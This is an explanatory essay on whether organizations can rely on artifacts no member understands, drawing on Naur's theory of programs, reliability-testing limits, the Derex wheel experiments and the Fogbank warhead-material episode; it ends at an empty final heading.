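# Can organizations reliably build artifacts that no member or team understands?

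## What it means for an organization to understand what it builds

Many artifacts, such as the telephone system, work even though no single person understands them. Airliners, tax systems and microprocessors combine the work of thousands of people, each of whom knows a small part. Some artifacts also contain parts that nobody can explain. People depend on such things every day, usually without harm. The question of when that dependence is justified concerns engineers who study failure, philosophers who study knowledge and, now that AI systems write software, AI safety researchers.

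In *Designing Engineers* (1994), Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT, described a conference on technological literacy where a sociologist reported that fewer than 20 percent of Americans knew how their telephone works. Bucciarelli wondered whether he knew himself. He could dial a number, and he could picture a diaphragm that vibrates with the voice and drives a coil through a magnetic field. He also wondered whether the speaker knew how the network routes a long-distance call, how it suppresses echo, or how rival companies use it at the same time. He finally asked, "Does anyone know how their telephone works?"

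In February 2026, Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who once worked at Netflix, brought the passage into a dispute about AI-written code. Simon Wardley, a writer on business strategy, had warned against building things without understanding how they work. Adam Jacob, a co-founder of the software company Chef, thought AI was too useful to give up. Bruce Perens, an early leader of the open-source movement, pointed out that many programmers already have wrong ideas about the processors and operating systems beneath their code. In *Nobody knows how the whole system works*, a post on his blog Surfing Complexity, Hochstein agreed with all three and with Bucciarelli. He wrote that knowledge of a complex technology is always partial and that AI will make this worse, but that people have lived with partial knowledge for a long time.

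Wardley answered in the comments that an executive who never reads code relies on a chain of people who do, from managers who used to write it to senior developers who review juniors' work. The executive delegates attention, but someone in the chain still understands the code or could work it out. With AI-written code, Wardley argued, "the delegation has extended to comprehension." Later that year, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a developer, Florian Herrengt, describing how this happens in an office. One colleague asks another where some data comes from, neither knows, and they ask an AI model, which gives a long answer that neither can judge.

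Bucciarelli and Wardley describe different conditions. In Bucciarelli's telephone system, somebody understands each piece, though nobody understands them all, whereas Wardley fears there will be pieces that nobody understands. So the long and mostly successful history of telephones is reassuring about AI-written code only to the extent that somebody still understands the pieces.

### Three abilities

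Bucciarelli's first problem was that "knowing how a telephone works" might mean being able to dial or being able to describe the physics. A useful definition of understanding has to say what the person who understands can do. The philosopher Sven Delarivière argues in *Collective Understanding* (2020) that we can judge understanding only by abilities, since nobody can look into Euclid's mind to check that he understood geometry. A single right answer is weak evidence because a student can memorize it, but a student who has only memorized it soon fails when the examiner rewords the question, asks for an analogy or changes one of the facts. Delarivière defines understanding something as having enough of the abilities appropriate to it.

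The abilities that matter most in understanding an artifact are predicting what it will do, explaining why, and changing it without breaking it. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. A person who bakes the same cake every week can predict that it will rise, but she may never need to explain why until she moves to the mountains and the cake collapses. She then has to change the recipe without knowing which quantity to adjust.

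Understanding in this sense always depends on the task. A caller, a repair crew and a designer of switching equipment need to predict, explain and change different things, so the caller doesn't need to be able to do the designer's job. Understanding also comes in degrees, so we should ask whether an organization understands an artifact well enough for what it is about to do with it.

### Coverage, gaps and opaque parts

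An organization has full coverage of an artifact when, for each part and each interaction that matters, at least one member understands it. A small building crew can have full coverage of a house even though nobody on the crew could build it alone. The electrician knows the wiring, the plumber knows the pipes, and the site manager knows where the two must not meet.

A gap between parts occurs when people understand each part but all miss some interaction between them. In *Group Understanding* (2021), the philosopher Kenneth Boyd gives the example of a car that makes an odd noise because of a combination of faults in its brakes and wheel alignment. Neither a brake specialist nor an alignment specialist will find the cause if they never compare notes.

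Software companies routinely build systems that no one engineer fully understands, partly by design. As Hochstein explains in *The demon of the gaps* (2026), engineers divide a large system into components so that each person needs to know only one of them, plus the interfaces of its neighbors. This lets hundreds of people work at once, but it becomes a problem when components interact in a way nobody expected, a kind of failure the sociologist Charles Perrow called a "normal accident." Several services may report errors together, or none may report any while customers see wrong results. The engineers then have to work out together, during the emergency, how the components normally interact.

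In a follow-up post, *Synthesis is harder than analysis*, Hochstein compares analysis to differentiation and synthesis to integration. Finding the slope of a curve at a point requires knowing only how the curve behaves nearby, and there is a mechanical procedure for it. Finding the area under the curve requires knowing its behavior over the whole interval, and no such simple recipe covers every case. The comparison is loose, but it suggests why adding specialists does not by itself close gaps in understanding. Specialists bring local knowledge, but each new component adds more pairs that might interact.

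An opaque part is one that works but that nobody can explain. A bakery may keep a sourdough starter alive for decades by feeding it on a schedule, though nobody there can say which microbes make it work or why it makes better bread than the bakery next door's starter. The bakers can predict within limits how the starter will behave, but changing the flour is risky because they don't know how the starter works.

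Gaps and opaque parts call for different remedies. An organization can close a gap by having the right people meet, because together they already know most of what is needed. A meeting will not explain an opaque part, because nobody there understands it. The organization has to either research the part or find a way to trust it without an explanation.

### Can a group understand what no member does?

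If understanding consists of abilities, an organization with full coverage seems to understand things that none of its members understands. Philosophers disagree about whether this is literally true.

Many of them start from the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's account, in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), of how the crew of the USS *Palau* brought the ship safely to anchor after a serious malfunction. Hutchins concluded that no one on the bridge could have done it alone, including the captain, the navigator and the chief who supervised the navigation team. The crew did some of the thinking in parallel and some in coordination, and part of it took place outside anyone's head. Boyd argues that anchoring the crippled ship safely took knowledge and no member had enough of it, so the simplest explanation is that the crew had it. He offers the same kind of argument for understanding, which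 he calls a motivation rather than a proof.

On a modest account, a group understands something when all or most of its members do. Boyd raises two objections. First, suppose one historian blames the fall of Rome on barbarian invasions and another blames corruption, when either would have sufficed. Each understands the event to some degree, but the pair cannot give a consistent explanation to anyone who asks, so it is odd to credit the pair with understanding. The second objection is a voting paradox. Suppose an event has two causes, and in a group of three, one member accepts only the first cause, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts both. Each cause would pass a vote by two to one, but the full explanation would fail by two to one. Whether the group holds the explanation therefore depends on whether its members vote on the causes separately or together.

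The bolder view is that a group's understanding does not depend solely on whether its members understand. Boyd calls one difficulty for this view the problem of distributed grasping. Most philosophers think that understanding a fact takes not only true beliefs but also a grasp of how the reasons bear on it, good enough that the person can explain the fact in her own words or handle a slightly different case. If each member of a group holds one of the reasons, the group has all the beliefs, but it is hard to say who or what grasps how they bear on the fact.

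Boyd compares a group's grasp of an explanation to a physical grip. In Boyd's example, a man falls into a fast river, a friend throws him a rope, and three more people have to take hold before they can pull him out. The group has a grip that no member has. A group grasps an explanation when its members hold the reasons between them and rely on one another, each aware of contributing to a common goal that he could not reach alone. Boyd also contrasts two garages with equally skilled specialists. In one they trust each other and work in sequence, while in the other they work haphazardly and keep rechecking each other's repairs. Both would get rid of the noise from the brakes and alignment, but only the first could tell the owner what had caused it.

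The example is a good one, but mutual reliance may be the wrong lesson to draw from it. Specialists who trusted each other completely but never spoke would also miss the cause of the noise. Boyd mentions communication when he explains how the better garage finds the cause, and communication is probably the main reason it does. The worse garage also tends to fix its cars, only more slowly, so by Boyd's account a group can do dependable work with much less understanding than another group has.

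Federica Malfatti (2022), in *Understanding phenomena*, defends the bolder view with a different argument. She holds that understanding something requires reasonably endorsing a good theory or model of it, which means taking the theory or model to be good enough for finding things out. She first imagines a panel of medical experts who disagree about COVID-19 and settle on everybody's second choice, which turns out to be right, but she concedes that the panel may have been lucky. Her better case is a group of science teachers who all privately deny that humans are changing the climate. Asked to run an information desk, they study the scientific reports and agree that as a group they will stand by the scientific consensus. By Malfatti's definition, the group understands climate change even though none of its members do, because only the group endorses the theory.

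Her argument shows that a group's commitments can differ from those of its members, but it is less useful for the telephone case. Each teacher can explain the theory and draw predictions from it but isn't convinced of it, whereas a telephone engineer lacks most of the relevant knowledge.

Delarivière comes closer to the engineering case. He asks when talk about a group is more than shorthand for talk about its members, and he compares two extremes. In the Composite Class, people chosen at random take turns adding answers to one exam. Some answers are expert, but treating the class as a single thinker wouldn't help anyone predict the next one. On the Expert Planet, every inhabitant plays the part of one neuron in an expert's brain, and the planet passes the exam. The inhabitants' own opinions don't affect the answers, so an observer has to treat the planet as the thinker to predict them. Real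 groups fall in between. A group that adopts the majority opinion is easy to describe member by member, but this gets harder as the group splits tasks more finely and its members reshape each other's contributions. Delarivière leaves open whether talk about any actual group is more than shorthand.

Khalifa and Goldberg reply in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?* that we don't need to assume such group thinkers exist. They argue that "the neuroscience community understands how hunger affects aggression" is a loose but useful way of saying that at least one neuroscientist understands this, partly thanks to the community, and has communicated it in the way the community expects. They accept the odd consequence that astronomers as a community understood planetary orbits in 1543, when Copernicus had published but most of his colleagues disagreed with him. They limit the claim to whole scientific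 communities and take no position on laboratories or other small groups.

Khalifa and Goldberg's translation depends on the words "at least one", because it works only where some individual has put the whole explanation together, as Copernicus had. If Hutchins is right about the *Palau*, no such person was on the bridge, and anyone who applied this translation to ships would have to deny that the crew understood what it was doing. That position is coherent, but it leaves the crew's success to be explained some other way, and both sides agree that the explanation must mention who knew what and how they passed it on. For judging an organization, it is enough to speak of collective understanding, meaning understanding that a group holds through its members' partial knowledge and the links between them. Collective understanding can be checked by the same three abilities, by seeing how the organization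 handles a fault it has not seen before or a change it did not plan for.

### The theory of a program

If collective understanding resides in people and the links between them, an organization can lose it when those people leave. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, thought that documentation could not prevent this loss for large programs.

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge in the programmers' heads, which he called the theory of the program, and that the program text is secondary. A programmer who has this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the real-world affairs it deals with, justify why each part is as it is, and respond constructively to requests for changes.

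His main evidence was a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a machine. One group built it, and a second group set out to extend it for a slightly larger programming language. The second group was highly motivated, had the full program text with notes and extensive written discussion of the design, and could ask the first group for advice. Yet in several major cases it proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, and it ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length. The first group spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Later, other programmers took over the compiler without the first group's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible under their additions but no longer did any good.

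Naur argues that the second group could not learn the theory by reading because changing a program well depends on seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does. In his view, nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, just as nobody can write down a rule for recognizing a face. Newcomers therefore have to learn the theory by working alongside people who have it.

Telephone engineers had met something similar. Peter Ludemann, who commented on Hochstein's February post, worked on an early all-digital telephone switch in 1977. His team of computer scientists tried to capture a century of telephone practice in a few neat layers of software, but failed. The company lent them a veteran engineer named George. All day, programmers went to his office, described one piece of old equipment signaling to another, and asked what would happen next. George thought for a bit or checked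 his binders, then told them.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and this becomes apparent only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can answer intelligently. He wrote that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is strictly impossible, and that a new team would usually do better to discard the text and solve the problem afresh. His two cases, the compiler and an industrial monitoring system of some 200,000 lines, are too few to establish impossibility, and he admitted that a new team rarely starts with no knowledge of the old theory. The weaker claim, that text and documents leave out much of what people need in order to change a program safely, holds up well. It also underlies the recent worry about cognitive debt, the shortfall between what a team understands of its software and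 what its work requires.

### What testing alone can establish

Naur's dead program, which still runs and produces useful results, is reliable without being understood. Reliability is the probability that an artifact does what is required, under stated conditions and for a stated time. Testers can estimate it by running the artifact and counting failures, without examining its internals. For an opaque part, they may have no other way to estimate it.

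Suppose an artifact has passed n trials without a failure, and each trial independently has the same probability p of failing. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred clean trials therefore support a claim that the failure rate is less than 1 percent, and three thousand support a claim of less than 0.1 percent.

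Testing can show fairly quickly that a system meets a modest reliability target. To show fewer than one failure per thousand hours, a tester needs 3,000 hours without a failure, or about four months with a single copy. But aircraft controls and similar systems have to meet far stricter targets. Showing fewer than one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with a single copy.

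In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA worked through the consequences for a target ten times stricter still, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take over 1.1 million years, on average, to produce a first failure. Testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years, and they remark that budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies. A product with a million users can accumulate three billion hours of use in four months, but this means testing it on customers.

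Engineers could instead try to extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as they find and remove bugs, since a curve fitted to the early figures might predict the later ones. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent over the first six bugs, but by the fitted curve, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last bugs would be so rare that, across the six programs, finding the final one alone would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli were equally skeptical of running several separately written versions of a program and letting them vote, because the calculation assumes that the versions fail independently and nobody can confirm that at such low rates.

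They found one exception. Testing can take much less time if a system receives inputs rarely and testers can try each one quickly. A system that handles one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, would need a little over a year of testing. This doesn't help with flight controls, which take in ten or more inputs every second, but it could help with an artifact that makes a few large decisions a year.

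Other specialists agree about the general limit. Bev Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim on scientific grounds "relatively modest," and he and Lorenzo Strigini wrote in 1993 about the difficulty of establishing ultra-high dependability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software while conceding that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. As a rough rule, someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees a system run for a year without failing, should give it only even odds of running a second year without failure.

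All of these figures assume that the trials are independent and that the conditions stay the same, and both assumptions are easy to break. A thousand repetitions of the same easy case provide little more evidence than one. The conditions include the artifact itself, so a program that somebody has just repaired is strictly a new program with no failure-free trials yet. In practice, engineers carry over some confidence from the old version, or from the old surroundings to new ones, because they judge that the differences do not matter. That judgment draws on understanding, so nobody can make it with much assurance for an opaque part. The safe course is to keep such a part within its operating conditions, the range of inputs and surroundings in which it has already worked reliably.

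One way to get beyond trials is to prove that software is correct. Software does not wear out, and as Butler and Finelli observe, a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, which states what an artifact must do, separate from how it does it. A machine-checked proof, in which a small trusted program has verified every step, can show that the software meets a precise specification for every input the specification covers, including those nobody would have thought to test.

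## The wheel experiment: improvement without understanding

People made good bows and kayaks long before anyone could prove anything about them. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argued that technologies improve largely because people keep small changes that work and pass them on, rather than because individuals reason out how the tools work. They argued that humans may be smarter than other animals, but no individual is nearly smart enough to acquire all the information needed to survive in even one habitat. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people tend to copy whoever seems most successful, so a useful change can spread even if nobody knows why it is useful.

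Relying on insight may sometimes even make a practice worse. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but traces of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the years. A cook who trusted her own judgment might skip a step because the food tasted fine without it.

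Such examples cannot show how much the inventors understood, because nobody recorded their reasoning. In a study published in 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi therefore had people develop a small technology in a laboratory in Lille, where the researchers could watch it develop and question the participants.

### Five students and a wheel

The technology was a wheel that rolled one meter down a sloping track. It had four spokes at right angles, each carrying a weight of about 100 grams. Each weight could sit at any of 12 positions, so there were 12⁴, or 20,736, possible arrangements. The students had to find one that made the wheel roll fast.

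Two properties of the wheel determine its speed. One is its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set the wheel spinning. Each weight contributes its mass times the square of its distance from the axle, so a weight contributes about 33 times as much at the outermost position as at the innermost. Wheels with their weights close to the axle speed up more easily.

The other property is the position of the center of mass, the point where the wheel would balance. At the start, one spoke pointed straight up and another pointed forward, down the track. Moving the weights on those two spokes outward puts the center of mass above and ahead of the axle, and its fall helps turn the wheel. But moving weights outward also raises the moment of inertia, so the best wheels are a compromise. One good arrangement keeps three weights close to the axle and moves only the top one out.

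Seventy French students took part, in 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials. In each trial, the student chose positions for the weights on a computer, an experimenter set the weights and released the wheel, and the computer displayed the speed. Everyone after the first student in a chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned more if their own wheels and their successor's wheels were fast. After the trials, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that the two would be equally fast. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in center of mass.

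The average speed on the last trial rose from 123.6 meters per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, cutting a run from about 29 seconds to about 25. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 meters per hour. The average test score went from 4.60 to 4.47 out of 10, and guessing among the three answers would have earned 3.3. "They had no clue about why it works," Derex told Scientific American, in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*.

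That puts it too strongly. The students scored somewhat above chance, and they did not search blindly, since most of their wheels had the center of mass either at the axle or above and ahead of it, where it helps. Olivier Morin, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, told Scientific American that an imperfect causal understanding is still an understanding. The evidence that the scores stayed flat is also rather imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the change from one student to the next ran from a loss of 0.34 points to a gain of 0.25, so the data do not rule out a gain of about one point over the whole chain.

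### Passing on theories

The students may have learned little because each saw only what the last one had done, not why. Derex and his colleagues ran another 14 chains in which each student also left the next a written theory of less than 340 characters. Speed rose at about the same rate as before. Understanding again barely changed, although the last students in these chains did slightly better on the test than those in the other chains. In the university's announcement, *Can technology improve even though people don’t understand what they are doing* (ASU News, 2019), Derex said most participants had produced incorrect or incomplete theories.

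Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one that was right about inertia, 17 received one that was right about the center of mass, and 6 received one that covered both. The other 18 theories were irrelevant. Students who had read about inertia built compact, balanced wheels. They then did better than students without a theory on the test's inertia questions, but worse on the center-of-mass questions. Theories about the center of mass had the opposite effect.

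The likely reason is that a theory limited what its reader tried. Among the students who had inherited no theory, those who happened to build only balanced wheels also knew more about inertia than about the center of mass. Because the wheel had only two properties to learn, a better understanding of one made up for a worse understanding of the other. Derex and his colleagues point out that this balancing is unlikely in a technology with many properties, where a student who learned one of them well could fail to learn all the others.

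Between them, the students had both halves of the explanation, like the brake and alignment specialists who never compare notes. A short conversation might have let them combine the halves, but the experiment didn't allow one, since each student worked alone and left only a sentence or two.

What people hand down also affects how much their successors explore. In *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Perez and Derex (2026) asked 400 people to assign eight guests to eight rooms without knowing the guests' preferences. Some inherited a predecessor's complete arrangement, some inherited only a rule that two particular guests must be neighbors, and some inherited nothing. Over 11 attempts, people who inherited an arrangement tried 7.8 different ones on average, while people who inherited a rule tried 9.15, about as many as those who inherited nothing.

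Both kinds of inheritance raised scores, and by the last trial neither group was reliably ahead. But the share of correct rules grew over the generations only in the chains that passed on rules. This suggests an organization that hands down only finished designs may keep improving them without learning much about them.

### The dispute over the test

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a group in Lyon led by the psychologist François Osiurak questioned the original test because "no difference" was never the right answer. Students who assumed that the three answers were equally common could have chosen it about a third of the time and lost those points. This would lower everyone's score and make differences between students harder to see. It would not obviously turn a large rise into a slight fall, though, and finding out required running the experiment again.

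The Lyon group built a copy of the wheel with a steel axle instead of a wooden one. They wrote new 24-question tests without the "no difference" answer and added a control group with no experience of the wheel. In their results, published in 2021, understanding rose along with speed. Their follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, reports the same pattern when successors received only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels. The arrangements also grew more alike over the generations. The group takes this as evidence that people partly reconstruct a good design by reasoning about it, rather than simply copying it.

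*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the experiment, run in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. The researchers returned to testing participants on ten pairs of wheels but removed "no difference" as an answer, and they graded every written theory from 0 to 4. The wheels got faster again. The theories improved over the first four generations and got worse in the fifth, whose members knew that nobody would read theirs. Test scores rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed, but people with better theories tended to have faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed because it asked participants to compare wheels, when what they had practiced was building them.

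In effect, the Gothenburg study separately measured the three abilities that make up understanding: prediction on the test, explanation in the theories and change in the trials. This makes it less surprising that the test scores did not follow the wheel speeds. The theories are also imperfect evidence of understanding. All participants after the first in each chain read their predecessor's theory before writing their own, so the theories could have improved through copying and small repairs, as the wheels did. Participants who inherited a fast wheel also had a better example to describe, so the fast wheels may have led to the good theories rather than the reverse.

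All three laboratories found that wheels get faster along a chain. The Lyon and Gothenburg results cast doubt on the claim that understanding does not improve as the wheels do. But Derex and his colleagues had claimed only that improvement does not require accurate causal understanding, and evidence that the two rise together does not refute that. The Lille chains that passed on theories improved about as fast as the others, though few of the theories covered both properties.

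Partial understanding may still have helped a good deal. Using an earlier computer task, *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) found that reasoning plays an important role in producing innovations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats it as an open question whether cumulative improvement depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it.

The wheel experiment also leaves open whether one student with 25 trials would have done as well as five students with five trials each. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, made that kind of comparison with a different task, in which people invent virtual tools and use them to build totem poles. Individuals who came back for four sessions far outscored chains of four people with one session each. After three sessions,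 the individuals needed 3.2 minutes of a 25-minute session to rebuild what they had already invented, while newcomers in the chains needed 8.7 minutes to rebuild what they had inherited. Derex and colleagues doubt that this is a fair test of culture, because the individuals get so much more practice. The comparison is still relevant to staff turnover, because an organization loses that practice when it replaces an experienced person with a newcomer.

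### What the laboratory made easy

The wheel was unusually easy to improve without understanding it. The goal, the wheel and the track stayed the same from the first student to the last, and one number measured success. Students learned their wheel's exact speed within about half a minute, and a wheel that did not roll cost them only a little money. As Högberg and colleagues note, the students also could not invent anything new. They could only eliminate poor arrangements from a fixed set.

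Few organizations work under such conditions. Customers want several things at once and change their minds. Feedback can take years, as with the cyanide in manioc, and by then people may not connect the harm to the skipped step.

Learning from failure can also do too much damage. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, imagine villagers comparing ways to tie up a canoe. Only a storm would show which knot is best, and it would sweep away the canoes tied with bad ones. A villager who can explain why her knot holds against the tide but comes loose with one tug gives the others a way to choose without losing a boat. Her explanation might be wrong, and the storm would still be the better test. But where failures are rare and destructive, an organization has few trials to learn from, so it has to rely more on reasons.

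O'Madagain and Tomasello also argue that people who copy a technique without knowing the reason for it will struggle when conditions change. In their thought experiment, an apprentice watches adults wrap sinew around an arrow just below the stone tip. The sinew's main purpose is to keep the shaft from splitting on impact, though it looks as if it is there to hold the tip on. In a new place without sinew, the apprentice may fit a copper ring, which holds the tip but does not reinforce the shaft, so the first arrow to hit something splits. An apprentice who knew the reason would have looked for something that strengthens the shaft, such as a cloth wrap. Something similar happened with Fogbank, a nuclear-warhead material whose production failed when an impurity that nobody had known was essential disappeared from its ingredients.

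The wheel experiment did not test what happens when conditions change. ASU News' *Study looks at human cultural adaptation and the effects of ancient climate* (2022) describes a closer test, using simulated worlds in which groups came to rely on learning from others while conditions were stable. When conditions changed, the inherited information became outdated, and the groups went back to individual learning.

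Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, studied what people pass on by having 1,093 people play a fishing game in 12 groups of six generations each. Players chose baits, saw what they caught and left written advice, and the researchers favored the advice of the players who had chosen best. In half the groups, each bait kept attracting the same fish. In the other half, which bait attracted which fish changed with every generation, though nobody told the players.

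By the last generation, 95.5 percent of the messages in the stable groups mentioned bait and only 23.6 percent mentioned fish. In the changing groups, 78.7 percent mentioned fish, so successors learned what to aim for but had to find the right bait themselves. Most messages in the changing groups also mentioned bait, usually to explain which bait caught which fish. Those explanations were true for their writers but often out of date when the next player read them, and only the stable groups reliably improved.

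So passing on reasons is not always enough. The apprentice's reason would have helped because arrow shafts still split in the new place, even though the materials had changed. In the fishing game, the link between bait and fish itself changed, and advice about which fish to look for was more useful.

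## Fogbank: a warhead material with an unrecognized essential impurity

Fogbank's makers produced the secret warhead material for over a decade without knowing that their process depended on an impurity, so they could not pass that knowledge on. The government then closed their plant, and the impurity's role became known only after engineers tried to repeat the process in the 2000s.

Most of what is publicly known comes from two 2009 publications. *Nuclear Weapons*, an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress, covers the dates, the money and the management. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, an article in a journal of Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, explains what went wrong in the manufacturing process.

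### Closing one plant and opening another

According to Jonathan Last's *The Fog of War* in the Washington Examiner, workers at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank from 1975 until 1989, when they finished the last of the W76 submarine warheads. In the early 1990s the government decided to end production and dismantle the plant because nobody yet planned to rebuild the W76. It kept only a small pilot plant that had made test quantities.

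In 1996 the Department of Energy began a program to extend the lives of old warheads instead of designing new ones. In 2000 the program turned to the W76, which needed new Fogbank. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's agency responsible for the warheads, knew that making Fogbank would be one of the program's highest risks. According to GAO, NNSA had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, and almost everyone with production expertise had retired or left.

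NNSA therefore planned to build a new plant early enough to relearn the process. In the meantime, it would practice in the pilot plant, and it would develop a substitute material in case both efforts failed.

The new plant was supposed to open in March 2005, which would have left two years for trial runs. But Y-12 had not built a manufacturing facility in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. Late in the project, NNSA told the contractor to follow stricter safety rules. The manager of the W76 program, whose schedule depended on the plant, had no authority over its construction. The plant opened about a year late, which left about half the planned time for trial runs.

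Staff used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads. After funding resumed in 2004, they learned that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality, but they did less of this work than NNSA had planned.

NNSA had dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. In its own review of an earlier warhead program, NNSA warned against assumptions such as "we did it before so we can do it again." NNSA also had better reasons for dropping the substitute. Los Alamos could not show conclusively with computer models that a substitute would behave exactly as Fogbank did, and the Navy strongly preferred Fogbank because it had a record in nuclear tests. A substitute could never acquire one because the United States had stopped those tests in 1992.

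In March 2007, NNSA discovered problems with the final batches from the new plant. That month, NNSA's head, Thomas D'Agostino, told a House subcommittee that "we are not out of the woods yet," as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *FOGBANK* (2008). NNSA declared a "Code Blue," which made Fogbank a priority for the weapons laboratories and factories, and revived work on the substitute. It still finished the first refurbished warhead a year after its September 2007 target. By NNSA's account, successful production of Fogbank began in spring 2008.

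GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on fixing Fogbank production, $23 million on the substitute and $24 million on keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby. Last counts the $23 million twice, and the essay *how humanity forgot more than it ever knew* attributes the whole $69 million to rediscovering the process. Part of the Pantex money paid to maintain the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble, whereas after 1989 the government had let the people who knew how to make Fogbank disperse.

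### Too pure to work

According to the Los Alamos article's account of the same years, "most personnel involved with the original production process were no longer available" (quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*). Engineers reconstructed the process from historical records and ran it in a plant that met modern health and safety requirements. They then had production failures like some that the original scientists had noted.

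An investigation traced the problem to how the ingredients were purified. The original cleaning method left behind a little of one substance, which formed an impurity in the material. The impurity slightly changed the material's structure, and a later step depended on that change. The modern cleaning method removed more of the substance, so less of the impurity formed and the later step gave a worse product. The original makers had relied on the impurity without knowing it, and nobody had documented, tested or controlled its effect on the structure.

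Once the engineers understood this, they worked out how much of the impurity the process needed. They added a separate step to supply what was missing and monitored the level. NNSA recertified the process in 2008.

This gap between parts was harder to close than the one between the brake and alignment specialists. Even if the people who cleaned the ingredients had met the people who ran the later step, neither group would have had a reason to mention a trace of leftover contamination, so somebody had to investigate the material itself.

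### Lost knowledge and knowledge nobody had

People often describe the episode as forgetting. Philip Coyle, a former deputy director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* (May 2009), "I don't know how this happened that we forgot how to make fogbank." That August, NNSA denied having lost the recipe or the knowledge of how to make the material, in questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency conceded that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work, and attributed the other problems to the ordinary difficulty of starting up a complex process.

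The argument conflates knowledge that someone had but didn't record with knowledge that no one had. Suppose a brewery has always used calcium-rich well water, and its recipe simply calls for water. If the brewmaster retires without telling anyone how long he boils the hops, the brewery loses something he knew and could have written down. If the brewery then moves to a town with soft water and the beer tastes wrong, better notes would not have helped, because the brewmaster never knew that the calcium mattered and would have written only "water."

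Fogbank's makers took the first kind of knowledge with them when they left. They presumably knew which settings worked, how a good batch looked and what to do when a machine misbehaved. Records can restore much of this, but probably not all. If Naur was right that documents leave out much of the theory of a program, instructions for making a delicate material probably leave out a lot too. In this respect, GAO's complaint about the records was fair, and NNSA's denial was too sweeping.

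The role of the impurity was knowledge of the second kind. Even a complete set of instructions from the 1980s would have omitted it, because the people who wrote them didn't know it. If NNSA had rehired the whole original workforce and given it the new, cleaner ingredients, the first batches might well have failed in the same way, though the veterans might have diagnosed the problem faster.

Retellings tend to miss that nobody had recognized the impurity as essential. *how humanity forgot more than it ever knew* describes it as something that "no one had documented," as if somebody had known about it and failed to record it. A 2016 editor's column in MSDN Magazine, a publication for programmers, uses Fogbank to show that even a large investment in documentation cannot catch everything when a software team disperses. The conclusion is sound, but the impurity would have been missing from the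 instructions even if the Fogbank team had stayed together.

Old records can help people discover something the writers did not know, if the writers recorded observations as well as instructions. For example, a routine analysis of a chemical delivery might list a contaminant that nobody thought important at the time. The original scientists' notes on failed batches were this kind of evidence, because they described symptoms whose cause nobody had found. A surviving sample of the old product can be even more useful, because it contains the impurity even if nobody recorded it. In a magazine issue on preserving knowledge, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) cites production records from Rocky Flats, a long-closed weapons plant, as an example of old data leading to new work.

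The most direct way to find an unknown dependency is to make the product again under the new conditions and see whether it still works. NNSA's review of the earlier warhead program had recommended demonstrating processes early and often, and NNSA planned a pilot plant and two years of trial runs to do that. It failed to carry out this plan, which was a good remedy even for a problem NNSA could not have foreseen.

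### Did the lack of understanding matter?

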